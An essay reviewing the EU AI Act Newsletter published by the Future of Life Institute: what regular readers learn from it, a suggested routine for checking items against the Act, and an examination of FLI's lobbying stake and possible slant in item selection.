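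Subscribers don't necessarily read every issue, and few react in public. Eleven of the twelve issues from July to December 2025 had between 11 and 24 likes in Uuk's archive on Substack, which hosts the newsletter. The other, issue 81, on calls to pause the law, had 163.

### Recommendations

*Useful Resources from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a blog post published outside FLI in May 2024, before the Act was in force, recommended the AI Act Explorer to readers who wanted to explore the law, whether to comply with it or to contest it. The English version of the Act and its annexes then ran to 458 pages, so a search tool was clearly helpful. The post predates both the 2026 amendment and the rebuilt Explorer, so it isn't evidence that the current text is reliable. It also doesn't discuss the newsletter, so it can't show whether that is a good way to learn EU policy.

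Tech Policy Press has used Uuk himself as a guide to the subject. Jahangir (2026) began *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast interview from October, by asking him to outline the debate. Much like an issue of the newsletter, his answer covered the AI Office's new powers, its requests for information, speeches by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her technology chief Henna Virkkunen, and complaints from members of the European Parliament about gaps in liability law. Jahangir thanked him on behalf of listeners struggling to keep up, and help with keeping up is also the best reason to read the newsletter.

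### What a regular reader learns

Regular readers learn who holds which role in EU AI policy. In issue 115 alone, Uuk named Jean Carberry as chair of the AI Board, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës as the two leaders of the scientific panel, and Jim Hagemann Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI. He also names the journalists whose stories he summarises, so readers learn which reporters cover the Act closely.

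Procedure takes longer to learn, because an issue usually covers only one step of it. The summaries collected in *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* show, over several issues, how the scientific panel in Article 68 of the Act became a working committee. In October 2024 the Commission was holding a four-week consultation on draft rules for the panel, which it adopted the following March. In June 2025 it was looking for 60 experts who had a PhD or equivalent experience and were independent of AI providers. By November 2026 the panel's leaders were discussing with the AI Board how to work together.

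Readers can also follow disputes this way. In January 2026, Uuk led issue 94 with a call from 57 members of the European Parliament for a ban on AI applications that make sexual deepfakes. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, had produced many such images. The members also wanted the Commission to confirm that existing law banned these systems. A few issues later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Parliament had included a ban in its position on the 2026 amendment. The ban became law that July.

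The job notices are useful to anyone who wants to work in the field. Issue 54, in June 2024, opened with a call for national experts to join the AI Office on secondment (on loan from another employer, usually a public authority), which took up about half of the recording. Two issues from December 2024 also had a section on jobs, and one of them covered legal and policy posts at the Office. In August 2026 a banner on FLI's website advertised 40 new technical, legal and operational posts at the Office.

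A fortnightly newsletter works better for these notices than for short consultations, because applicants often have several weeks to apply. The call in issue 54 stayed open for another 45 days. Readers need to be more careful with the website's older job pages. One still invited people to "apply now" in August 2026, although the deadline had been 15 January 2025.

### What to get elsewhere, and a reading routine

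A company can learn from the newsletter that the Commission has published guidelines, but it still has to work out how they apply to its product. For that it needs the guidelines themselves and, if much depends on the answer, a lawyer. Readers also need another source for daily news. Uuk recommends five other newsletters, including one by his FLI colleague Mark Brakel and one from the Center for AI Safety, but judging by their descriptions, they cover AI or AI policy in general rather than EU law specifically.

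Reading summaries is also poor practice for writing policy documents. Someone who wants to learn how to answer a consultation should read real answers. For instance, the Commission promised to publish all the feedback on the draft rules for the scientific panel, so a learner could compare the draft with several organisations' comments to see which changes each wanted. The newsletter also supplies names, but readers have to meet people through events, consultations and work.

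A short routine can make up for some of this. Issue 115's open letter on enforcing the Act is a good item to try it on.

1. Pick one item from the issue and open the original. Note who is asking for what, and from whom.
2. Find the relevant articles in the AI Act Explorer. The powers in the letter are mainly in Articles 91 (requests for documents and information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (corrective measures, including withdrawing a model) and 101 (fines).
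3. Compare the wording and dates with the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, because FLI's copy has been out of date before.
4. Look for someone who disagrees, and read their argument in their own words.
5. Write down the next official step and its date.

After the second step, a reader would understand the letter better than from the summary alone. Requesting information, as the AI Office did in August 2026, is only the first of these powers, and the signatories want the Commission to be ready to use the others. The routine takes much longer than reading the issue, so one item a fortnight, or about two dozen a year, is realistic.

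### FLI's stake in the law

The fourth step matters because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbies on the law that Uuk reports on, and Uuk does some of the lobbying himself. Five days before issue 115 came out, he and Eliška Andrš published FLI's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The draft regulation sets out the procedure for cases the Commission brings over AI systems.

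Uuk and Andrš supported its safeguards on access to the file (the evidence in a case) and its limits on how long the Commission has to act. They asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. These requests are modest and technical, but an organisation like FLI could be one of those third parties, and Uuk was trying to influence the enforcement system he covers in the newsletter.

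He was much blunter in July 2025, when companies were trying to delay the Act. On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A few days earlier, 33 start-up founders and investors had complained that the code of practice was incomplete and that companies could not comply with unfinished rules.

Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, replied that the code was finished and voluntary. They argued that the duties themselves were in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act and that companies had known the starting date for about a year. They added that only a handful of companies faced the strictest rules, and that a delay would punish companies that had prepared in good faith. They described some of the industry's messaging as "propaganda" and urged the Commission to "resist these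 delay tactics". They also disclosed that FLI had taken part in the consultations on the code. The duties for general-purpose models started on time that August.

Uuk has also promoted his own opinions in the newsletter. He called issue 78, from May 2025, "Cutting Red Tape", and its one-line description was the argument of an article he had co-written for Fortune a week earlier. *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi, 2025) argued that European start-ups suffer from problems such as notary fees and differing national rules, whereas the Act's safety requirements for the most capable models apply to about ten very rich companies. Sten Tamkivi is a partner in a venture capital fund, so the argument did not come only from campaigners.

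The first item in issue 78 was a Commission report on almost 400 responses to its consultations, 47.2% of them from industry, so Uuk gave his own article more prominence than official news. The article also relied on a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts agreed that third-party assessments reduce systemic risks. FLI and Uuk's university, KU Leuven, were among the four institutions behind the survey. He and Tamkivi named all four, but the author note mentioned only his post at FLI.

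FLI has a reasonable reply to the charge of bias. The greeting at the top of an issue names FLI as the publisher, the description of issue 78 names Uuk as an author of the article, and the items link to their sources. The newsletter also includes opposing views, sometimes prominently. In November 2025 Uuk opened issue 89 with a draft German paper that proposed lighter requirements and one-year extensions. The description of issue 96, from February 2026, began with industry groups that wanted the 2026 amendment to go further, then covered civil society organisations that feared for fundamental rights.

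The disclosure is incomplete, though, because the greeting does not mention that FLI lobbies on the Act. The podcast's description mentions "policy engagement" and gives FLI's number in the EU transparency register, but a subscriber who only reads the emails could miss both. FLI also says the website aims to provide "helpful, objective information", which readers may take to mean that it has no position.

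### Testing for slant

Issue 81 is a good test because Uuk had a strong opinion about its main subject, the Commission's refusal to pause the Act. It came out on 8 July 2025, two days before his article with Caroli, and Uuk's lead item summarised a Reuters story. Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025) named Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML among the companies that wanted a delay of years. A shorter version, Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025), also mentioned pressure from several EU countries.

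Uuk included all of this in his lead item, as the list of episodes shows. He also noted that the Commission planned to simplify its digital rules later that year, mainly to reduce reporting by smaller companies, which was a partial concession to the critics. His wording was neutral, without the article's anger, but he reported who wanted a delay and not why they wanted it. His article gives more of the companies' reasoning than the lead item does, because he and Caroli had to describe the argument to answer it.

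A newsletter can be worded neutrally and still be biased in which items it includes. The table sorts twelve recent items (all six from issue 112 and the first six from issue 115) by whose views or actions they mainly report.

| Main subject of the item | Issue 112 | Issue 115, first six items |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions, officials and politicians | 3 | 5 |
| Think tanks, non-profits and other outside experts | 2 | 1 |
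| Journalists' own analysis | 1 | 0 |
| AI companies and industry groups | 0 | 0 |

Five of the twelve items are mainly about people who want stronger rules or firmer enforcement. Two of these cover the EU's push for a global agreement, and the other three cover Axel Voss's criticism of the Commission, the open letter, and a blog post from the Finnish organisation Sitra. None of the twelve is mainly about someone who wants lighter rules, though opponents appear briefly. In issue 112, Donald Trump calls the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", and the New York Times item mentions the possible economic cost to Europe of regulating alone.

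This sample is small, and it comes from an autumn when more people than usual were probably calling for enforcement, because AI agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems. Issue 96 suggests that industry gets more space when it is campaigning for a change in the law. A proper test would compare Uuk's choices with everything published about the Act in the same weeks. Even so, none of the twelve items mainly presents a company's case, which is a reason not to treat the newsletter as a balanced sample of opinion.

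Uuk has worked with some of the people he cites, such as Stuart Russell, who signed the open letter. In issue 94 he mentioned a post by Caroli and accurately introduced her as a former co-negotiator of the Act, but didn't say that the two had written together. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, and both people were relevant to the subject. Still, readers who don't know about these links could mistake views from one circle for independent agreement.

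Uuk seems to be more careful in the newsletter than when he speaks. In issue 112, he separated Voss's criticism of enforcement from the companies' duty to guard against losing control of their models. In the interview with Jahangir twelve days later, he combined the two, which made Voss seem to accuse companies of not doing enough. Voss may well think so, but the newsletter's summary doesn't include that accusation.

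FLI's stake is greatest in the rules for general-purpose models, which it spent years campaigning for. A reader following a dispute about those rules should also read at least one source from the other side, such as the chief executives' letter of July 2025 or a company's answer to a consultation. FLI's opinions make little difference to how far a reader can rely on it for the date of a meeting or the deadline for a job application.
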